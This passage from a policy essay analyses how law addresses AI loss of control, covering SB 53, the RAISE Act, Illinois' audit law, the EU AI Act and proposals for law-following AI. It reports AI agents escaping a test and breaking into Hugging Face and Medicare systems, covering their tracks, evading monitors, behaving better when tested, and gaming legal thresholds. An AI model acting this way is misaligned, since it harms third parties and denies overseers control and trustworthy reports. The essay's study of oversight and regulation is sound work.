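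For the most serious risks, they propose "maximin", or choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. They reason that nobody can put reliable odds on an AI catastrophe, and that avoiding extinction is worth giving up large benefits. One objection is that slow progress has a bad worst case too, such as a pandemic that better AI could have stopped. They reply that regulation is not a ban and that governments could relax it in an emergency. This is only partly convincing, because if a treatment takes years to develop, relaxing the rules once a pandemic has started would be too late.

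IBM took the opposite position before Congress, urging legislators to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Arbel and colleagues call this a grave mistake. But requiring approval for the technology would do little about some of the harms they list. Software that works as intended would still put people out of work, and a licensing agency could not tell whether an employer would use a general-purpose model to rank applicants unfairly. Their argument is strongest where the harm is irreversible and happens before anyone can sue, as it could if a developer published a model that was dangerous no matter who used it.

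### What alignment changes

Most of the reasons for going beyond liability would apply to a dangerous technology with no goals of its own. A dam can do more damage than its owner can pay for, and so can an AI model that obeys a terrorist. The remedy depends on the size of the possible harm, whether or not misalignment causes it.

Those responsible for AI harms escape lawsuits mainly because of secrecy and weak enforcement, as in the hiring cases and the intrusions that victims did not notice. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends comprehensive safety documentation for frontier AI, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such documentation would help victims whether a developer had built a misaligned model or only stored passwords carelessly. Alignment matters here only if an agent misreports its own actions, because the developer's records may then be wrong.

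Regulation costs more to run when there are more firms to inspect. A regulator could inspect the few companies that train frontier models fairly cheaply, but not the millions of businesses that use those models.

Alignment problems most affect what a developer knows about its own risks. Shavell's case for liability assumes that a firm usually understands those risks, but a developer may not if its model behaves better in tests than in use. Suppose the developer in the disaster example believes the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 1%, and that care would cut it to 0.02%. Even with unlimited assets, the developer would expect care to save it only $80 million in damages, so it would not spend the $300 million that care costs. Higher damages would not reliably correct this mistake, and an insurer relying on the same tests would set its premium too low. A model that concealed its faults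 until it could do great damage would also cause no smaller accidents beforehand to reveal the risk.

Liability can make this ignorance worse. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to do both. He therefore wants the government or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are looking for risks and reducing them.

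Regulators could not measure a model's goals any better than its developer can, so requiring their approval would not remove the uncertainty. Independent testers can at least look for problems that a developer would prefer not to find. Regulators can also limit which systems a model may control, as they could for any unreliable machine, without first knowing its goals.

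## What do laws aimed at loss of control require, and what do they cost?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its developer and operator, who cannot readily stop or correct it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers this danger. All four put duties on the few companies that train the largest models, and most of these duties apply before any harm occurs.

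The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to naming alignment. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself. The binding duties are in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

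California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as built on the same template. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. That was three days before OpenAI's models got out of their test.

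| Law | Covers | Triggers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Offering such a model in the EU; a serious incident | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
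| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Releasing a model; assessing risks from internal use; a critical safety incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus operating in the state | Framework and model reports as in California, incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
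| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus each passing year | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and an annual independent audit | As in New York | Disclosure statement January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |

The Illinois row is based on the engrossed bill, the version that passed the state Senate. The New York date comes from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

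### A duty to keep one's own promises

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things. The first is a form of misuse, in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

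A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. Each company decides how to address these subjects. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

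The state can therefore hold a company to its own promises, but a company that promises more can be fined for more. Suppose one developer's framework says it will shut down any agent that evades a monitor, while a rival's says only that it will "review" such events. If both leave such an agent running, California can fine only the first for this. Either company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

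California also has no routine way to find out whether a company is keeping its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law has no inspections, but its whistleblower rules are fairly strong. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and tell them each month what it has done in response. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report violations.

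None of the state laws requires a model to be aligned. A developer could find a serious risk, publish a summary of it and release the model without violating SB 53, provided its framework allowed the release. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The rewritten law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists only duties to publish, report and follow the framework. Similarly, in 2024 Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

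The EU goes further because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories consider whether a model tends to depart from human intent or values, and agree to proceed only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself, subject to review by the EU's AI Office. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

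As for whose values count, the state laws mainly protect the developer's and user's control over the model. A model that obeys a ruthless operator is not evading anyone's control, so these laws don't cover it unless it helps with a weapon or commits one of the listed acts on a huge scale. They address direct alignment and add a limit on extreme harm. The EU code gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. This at least refers to a list of rights that legislators have adopted, but the code does not explain how a model should act when two of those rights conflict.

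### Losing control without having to report it

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the intrusion fits the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" badly. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk was on the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

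The remaining clause covers models that deceive their own developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Agents that cover their tracks during a hacking test might qualify, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of the developer. But the state would have to prove the increase in risk, and OpenAI would have reason to dispute that increase. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not qualify.

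New York and Illinois copied the definition of an incident. Their 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that meet that definition. The EU code comes closer, since its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. The Australian proposal to require reports of "misaligned behaviour" would be broader than any of these.

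Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem by requiring reports of failures that hurt nobody. An American airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board if a flight-control system malfunctions, even if the aircraft lands safely. Extending AI reporting to harmless failures would cost developers little and would give regulators the early warnings that Weil's liability scheme depends on. The law would have to define a near miss so that not every failed test counted, or officials would receive more reports than they could read.

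The penalties are small next to the companies' revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, so it would have to prove 600 violations to reach that sum. A $1 million fine cannot make a precaution costing hundreds of millions worthwhile. A company's published framework may matter more in an ordinary lawsuit, where a plaintiff could use the company's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness.

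The laws also cost the public little. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering them. In both states a company must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details but not how the model behaves, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

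### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its terms resemble the Illinois audit, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

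A company that breaks the commitment might still get into legal trouble. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims generally. A signatory that advertised an outside audit but never commissioned one could violate both laws. Quietly dropping out or hiring a lenient auditor probably wouldn't violate either law.

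Members of Congress have introduced bills, but none has become law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by California Republican Jay Obernolte with Democratic cosponsors including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would set uniform national requirements for testing and auditing models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). On November 19, Trahan outlined revisions that would keep stronger state laws in force and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Under her proposal, government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

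Of these proposals, Trahan's correction orders and Jayapal's charters come closest to requiring an aligned system, because an official could act on a model's behaviour. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. State law may meanwhile set the national standard. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called the strategy "reverse federalism". Illinois officials must also list any federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then comply with those instead.

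In Europe, the larger recent change came in August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

The Hugging Face intrusion has become the standard example in arguments about whether laws aimed at loss of control are needed. In November, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed how government should respond to it (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient (Bolt, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, 2026). Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

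Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies called again for tighter rules on November 30. The law professor Zephyr Teachout distrusts these calls. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the companies' proposals share the aim of freeing AI from ordinary law. She says they want immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and federal rules that override the states.

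Delangue's view carries weight because his company was the victim, but computer-crime law generally requires an intentional entry, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended one. Teachout's objection is the same as Slee's complaint about new legal categories. It applies much better to an exemption from antitrust law or a ban on state rules than to the three state laws. It doesn't fit those laws because they all provide that their duties add to those under other law.

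### Rules that miss their target

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four instruments that recur in American proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that a rule can fail to match the harm it is supposed to prevent, which they call vertical misalignment, and that it can also conflict with other things people value, which they call horizontal misalignment.

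Guha and colleagues give bioweapons as an example of a mismatch. In 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a living cell with a computer-designed genome, and Congress held hearings amid fears that amateurs would make new diseases. Those fears did not come true. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had helped students without scientific training identify pandemic pathogens and learn how to obtain them, and people again called for controls, this time on language models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argue that if a terrorist's main obstacle is getting materials and a laboratory, controls on those may do more good than controls on models.

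The comparison with Wikipedia covered models from 2023, so it is poor evidence about today's models. The argument about laboratories does not depend on that comparison, but it is about misuse. A model that evades its developer's control does not need a laboratory to do harm on a network.

| Instrument | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Conflict with other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The required information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need expertise to know what to ask for and check it | May defeat its purpose or burden some firms disproportionately |
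| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Too many registrations, evasion, poor coordination between agencies | May undermine independent evaluation |
| Licensing | Hard to set standards that suit every application | Hard to supervise and enforce | May protect established companies from competition |
| Auditing | Hard to agree on uniform criteria | Auditors may not stay independent | Effective but expensive |

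The state laws have the same problem as registration, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss a dangerous model just as one based on parameters can. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The Illinois audit is a good test of the framework used by Guha and colleagues, because no other state has such an audit. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor would report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. This is technically feasible. If a company promised to test every model for hacking ability before using it internally, an auditor can look for the test results and their dates. But the bill sets no standard for judging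 whether the test was any good.

Auditing the model's behaviour would be much harder. Suppose a legislature decided that an agent may try to evade monitoring in no more than one task in 10,000. An auditor who runs *n* independent tasks and sees no evasion can be 95% confident that the agent meets the standard if:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

An audit would need to observe about 30,000 tasks without a single attempt to evade monitoring to show that an agent makes such attempts in at most one in 10,000 tasks. That limit may still be too loose, since an agent that only just meets it and performs a million tasks a day would try to evade monitoring 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same in the audit as at work, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

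Under the Illinois bill, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year may hesitate to report bad news. The bill does prohibit either party from having a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor also gets unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

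Accountants have the same conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services auditors may sell to their audit clients and created a board to inspect auditors. The Illinois bill creates no such board, and it does not clearly stop a firm from selling other services to a developer it audits, unless those sales count as a financial interest.

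An audit must also have consequences. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports Bogen's view that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless governments have other tools as well. Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. The Illinois bill requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report, and it lets the attorney general seek a fine, but it does not let officials make the developer fix or withdraw the model.

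The Illinois audit is feasible largely because it checks a company's procedures rather than how its AI agents behave. Checking procedures has some value, since a company that expects an audit is less likely to skip its own tests. But if the agents evade those tests, the company could still pass the audit, and the result could reassure people who ought to worry.

### Restrictions that grow

Stricter measures require more than paying an auditor. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare controlling dangerous models with controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get.

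They think AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and, they estimate, the abilities of the best models become widely available within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would have to restrict models that anyone can download and limit access to the capable ones that companies sell online, which would take a licensing system with continuing power over releases. They ask supporters of such measures where the restrictions would end, and whether they would cover the movement of researchers between countries. Because other powerful software will follow AI, they fear a permanent expansion of state power over what people may build and publish.

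Historically, such restrictions have not always grown, but removing them can take years of litigation. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed was much narrower. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After terrorist attacks with dynamite, however, the FBI expanded its surveillance, and that expansion lasted.

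Proposed requirements for frontier AI were first weakened, then expanded. Newsom vetoed California's first bill and signed a weaker one, and New York dropped its limit on releases. Since then, the demands have grown from disclosure in California to audits in Illinois to the correction orders and charters proposed in Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan predict this pattern, but the correction orders and charters are only proposals, and neither responds to ability alone, because agents had already broken into computers by then.

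They also object that if a country's main defence is control over a few expensive models, one discovery that makes training cheap can defeat it. They would rather spend on resilience. For computer security, this means paying people to find flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, which cannot afford experts. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They acknowledge that governments have neglected this work because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the president.

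Their essay is mainly about misuse, and its arguments don't all apply equally well to systems that act on their own. The chokepoint argument is weaker for these systems. A criminal who can't get one model will look for another, so withholding it may achieve little. But an agent that escapes from a test starts on its developer's computers, so a rule requiring the developer to contain it applies where the escape begins. Other companies' models limit what this rule can achieve but don't make it pointless. If fifty companies can train such agents and the rule binds five, the other forty-five remain a danger.

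Delay is also more useful against misalignment than against misuse, because the developer can use a few months to find and correct the fault in the model itself, if it knows how. When the risk is misuse, those months give defenders time to prepare for an ability that will spread anyway.

Resilience helps in both cases, but less when the agent is already inside the system. A company that gives an agent access to its payment system has let it past every outer defence, so the company depends on limits on what the agent may do, on monitoring, and on the agent's own behaviour. Fear of escalation applies to both kinds of danger, but a duty to contain one's own experiments restricts the public much less than a rule about which models people may use.

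### Do extreme risks crowd out present ones?

Critics of special treatment also suspect that talk of catastrophe may take attention away from discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children. Bogen and others noted in a September 2026 paper that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. They also warned that the companies could capture their regulators or turn the rules into "regulatory moats" against competitors.

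Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this suspicion in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias, or emphasised AI's benefits. They then reported how worried they were about various risks.

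The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. If the headlines had reduced concern about immediate harms, a sample of this size would have had a good chance of revealing it.

But the experiments measured concern, and people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. Legislatures have limited time and money, so a committee that spends a day on loss of control cannot spend that day on hiring software. Reading a few headlines in one sitting also differs from years of coverage and lobbying. To test for crowding out in government, researchers would have to track hearings, staff and money over time and compare places where interest in extreme risks rose with places where it did not.

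There is little sign so far that laws aimed at loss of control are crowding out laws on ordinary AI harms. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed both SB 53 and the law on companion chatbots within about two weeks. New York's companion-chatbot law took effect the month before its governor signed the RAISE Act. Of the almost 150 AI laws that American states enacted in 2025, only SB 53 and the RAISE Act were comprehensive frontier safety laws. Federal agencies abandoned disparate-impact enforcement because the president opposed the doctrine, not because of concern about rogue AI.

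Enforcement may run short of money. New York and Illinois charge developers for administrative costs, which protects other budgets, but in all three states the attorney general has to bring the lawsuits. The same office handles consumer fraud and often discrimination, so a long case against a frontier developer could take lawyers away from that work.

Federal preemption could do more damage than competition for attention. According to Teachout, the industry has pushed for a federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. A broad moratorium could suspend state rules on chatbots and hiring in exchange for national rules on catastrophe. Obernolte's bill is narrower because it would let states keep regulating harms involving children, employment and discrimination.

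## Can existing law serve as the standard for alignment?

The frontier-model statutes let developers decide how their models should behave, except where that behavior could cause a catastrophe. Some lawyers and computer scientists think ordinary law already provides a suitable standard. They would keep that law and build AI systems to obey it, an approach called legal alignment.

Using existing law as the standard would partly settle whose values count. Developers now make most of that choice. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its Claude models, for example, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In a democracy, legislators debate statutes in public and courts test them in real disputes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of the field by Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and fifteen colleagues, presents the legitimacy that law gains from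 this process as the main advantage of using it.

### Three uses of law

The simplest way to use existing law as a standard is to train a system to follow legal rules as if it were a person. An agent building a website would check the licence on a photograph before copying it, whether or not copyright law applies to the agent itself.

A developer can also borrow the methods judges use to interpret vague rules, and apply them to its own rules as well as to statutes. Suppose a company instructs its agent to "respect privacy", and a user asks the agent to use public information to identify who runs an anonymous social media account. The instruction does not settle whether combining public facts invades someone's privacy. The agent could compare the request with earlier cases and consider what the instruction was meant to achieve.

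Legal concepts can also shape the relationship between an AI assistant and its user. Agency law limits what people may do when they act on behalf of others, and sometimes requires them to ask for clarification. An AI assistant designed to follow similar rules would check with its user before making a payment the user had not clearly authorised.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering that avoids them. They advise against applying the law directly to software. Much of the engineering already exists in APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. For example, a bank's API could reject any transfer above $500 that the customer has not confirmed, even if the AI agent misbehaved. But they find that current alignment work lacks the duty of loyalty, which forbids an agent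 to serve a conflicting interest. They would add this duty, and they think existing controls and steady improvements in value alignment can then avoid the harms.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" because law covers only a small part of what a community values. They also say that legal alignment cannot replace the regulation of companies. A developer that built its system to obey the law is still responsible when the system fails, and legal alignment does not determine who compensates the victim. Regulation can also help legal alignment, for example by giving outside researchers access to the instructions that developers write for their models.

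### Agents that break the law for their users

An AI system can break the law by doing exactly what its user wants. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it breaks the law whenever this serves its user. Such an agent need not be reckless. It would obey the law when getting caught would hurt its user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because he could lose the shipment in a traffic stop. People also obey partly out of respect for the law. A henchman lacks that respect, so it would stop obeying as soon as obedience no longer served its user.

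Criminals would also like AI henchmen because these agents would not betray them for a lighter sentence and might have erasable memories. Many ordinary users might not mind an agent that broke the law in small ways for them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore expect a market for AI henchmen unless the law discourages it.

"Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws" proposes that developers build agents that refuse illegal orders but are otherwise loyal. It doesn't insist that agents obey every law perfectly. It gives priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and leaves open whether an agent may take some legal risk.

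*Law-Following AI 1*, an early online post about the idea, compares AI agents that obey the law with agents that ignore it, and suggests that most people would rather live among the law-abiding ones. One reader objected that an AI which followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That is true, but it assumes that someone can build such an AI and has decided whose preferences it should follow.

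### Filling one vacancy

Suppose a large American firm tells an agent to fill a customer-service job as cheaply as possible. There are 150 female and 150 male applicants, and assessing each one properly costs $10. The agent saves $750 by rejecting the 75 people who have recently been out of work for more than six months. Sixty of them are women, so 60% of the women and 90% of the men get through. The women's pass rate is 0.67 times the men's, and the gap is about six standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

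An agent built only to obey would weigh the saving against the firm's legal risk. If a $50,000 lawsuit has a 1% chance of happening, the expected cost is $500, so the agent uses the shortcut. At 2%, the expected cost is $1,000, and it doesn't. When federal agencies stopped enforcing the rule against disparate impact, they made lawsuits less likely, so the agent would now be more willing to use the shortcut, even though Congress has not changed the statute.

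A law-following agent would ask, as a court would, whether the shortcut measures the ability to do the job and whether another method would serve the firm as well. A gap in employment is poor evidence of how well someone answers customers' questions. The agent could save the same $750 by assessing 225 applicants chosen at random. It could not fix the imbalance by applying the shortcut only to men, because that would be intentional discrimination. But it would not reject a selection method just because the results were unequal. If the job required fluent Spanish, it could test for Spanish even if one group did worse.

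An agent with broader values would act differently depending on what those values were. If it cared most about merit, it might object to the random draw because good applications would go unread, and urge the firm to pay for all 300 assessments. If it cared about low-paid workers, it might question the word "cheaply" and suggest a higher wage. A law-following agent would have no duty to question the pay as long as the firm offered the legal minimum.

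| Agent | What it does with the shortcut | What could change its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Uses it if a lawsuit is unlikely enough | Stronger or weaker enforcement |
| Law-following | Drops it and draws 225 names at random | A new law or ruling, or proof that gaps predict performance |
| Value-aligned | Probably drops it, for reasons that depend on its values | The developer's choice of values |

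### Duties without rights

The vacancy is an easy case because a disparate-impact claim does not require intent. Many other laws, including those on computer break-ins, require intent and apply only to people and organisations.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that legislators impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, who have both rights and duties. An AI agent would instead be a "legal actor", which has duties even if it has no rights, the reverse of a small child, who has rights but few duties. They propose this because an agent can read a law and change its behaviour to comply. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they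 reject as a model.

One reply to the objection that software has no intentions is that courts cannot read human minds either. They infer a person's intent from what that person did and said. For an AI agent, a court could look at the instructions it received, how the developer trained it and the reasoning it wrote down before acting. But written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, so a record that shows no bad intent is weak evidence that there was none.

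Such duties could help fill the gap that the 2026 intrusions exposed. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent without legal duties cannot commit one. If the agent had a duty to stay out of other people's computers, a court could find that it had breached that duty even though nobody at the company wanted the break-in. Legislators or judges would still have to extend the rule to software.

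Legislators could also leave the agent without duties and apply the same test to the developer. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed making developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a competent adult did it. This approach would not require a new kind of legal entity.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that such entities exist anyway. Spanish investment funds and communities of apartment owners are not legal persons, but they have tax numbers and their own assets, and can be sued in their own names. Authorised unit trusts in Britain are similar. She suggests that an AI agent could have a ring-fenced fund to compensate victims, and that a regulator could approve the agent before release, as Spain's regulator does with investment funds.

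Treating an agent like an investment fund could also leave victims undercompensated, because claims against a fund don't normally reach the company that manages it. If an agent with a $5 million fund did $20 million of damage, its victims would be $15 million short unless the developer was liable as well. That would be the liability laundering Slee warned about. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to remain accountable, but a statute would have to make this explicit.

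### The letter and the spirit

An agent could follow the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. In the vacancy example, it might loosen its limit on employment gaps until 108 women and 135 men got through. The ratio would be exactly 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the difference would still be about four standard deviations, and the limit would have nothing to do with the job. A court could rule against the firm, because the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb.

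Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent can avoid such loopholes only by working out what a law is for, and that this takes moral or social judgement. On her account, following the spirit of the law amounts to value alignment, with all the disagreement that supporters of a legal standard hoped to avoid.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues reply that the legal profession has ways of dealing with loopholes. Lawyers may not bring frivolous claims, and judges avoid absurd readings of a statute. Developers could train agents to reason in these accepted ways and to treat the law as a standard for their conduct, instead of a set of penalties to avoid.

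This answers part of the objection. Interpreting a statute takes judgement, but less open-ended judgement than deciding what is fair. An agent working out what Congress meant to prevent can draw on the statute's text and decades of rulings, and a court can correct it. Using the law as the standard therefore leaves the developer with fewer choices about values, though still some.

Using existing law as the standard helps much less with the technical half of alignment. Hernandez Delgado points out that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why obedience to law should be easier to train than any other behaviour. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when oversight weakens. Clearer rules make violations easier to recognise only when someone is observing the agent's behaviour.

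### Foreign, unjust and incomplete laws

Laws also differ between countries. A firm in Texas might use an agent running on a server in Ireland to screen an applicant in Germany. Courts have long had rules for deciding which country's law applies, and an agent could look them up along with the relevant statutes. Someone must still decide who chooses the applicable law. If users could choose, they would have a reason to pick the country with the most permissive laws.

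Sometimes an agent cannot obey one country's law without breaking another's. For example, an American court may order a company to hand over records that European privacy law forbids it to send. International companies already pay lawyers to manage such conflicts. A sensibly designed agent would stop and ask a person, which takes time but does not require the agent to resolve a dispute between governments.

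Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues write that a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. An agent can obey many unjust laws without doing wrong, because they only permit the wrong. It cannot do so when a law commands the wrong, for example by requiring employers to report members of a persecuted minority. One proposal is to put international human rights above national law in such cases. That still relies on public agreements, but someone must decide when a national law violates them. An agent free to choose which laws to follow could also undermine the rule of law.

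Strict obedience can do harm under good laws too. Legislators set speed limits knowing that a driver will sometimes break them to reach a hospital, and many legal systems excuse some violations committed in an emergency. An agent that never broke any rule would be more rigid than legislators expected people to be.

Much harm is also legal. A firm can replace forty workers with software without breaking the law, and in most places a chatbot can legally flatter an adult all day. Other conduct is harmless when one person does it but not when millions of agents do, and legislators may not have thought to prohibit it. Legislators can change the law, and an agent built to follow current law would then have to change with it. This is an advantage over a fixed list of values, but it doesn't help people harmed before the legislature acts, and it depends on developers keeping the agent's legal sources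 up to date.

These questions remain open even among people who favour the idea. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss it, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

### Testing obedience

Most legal tests of AI measure what a model knows about law rather than whether it obeys the law. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks published in 2023, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but higher scores wouldn't show that they obey the law, because a model that broke the law for its user would also need to know it well to keep the user from getting caught.

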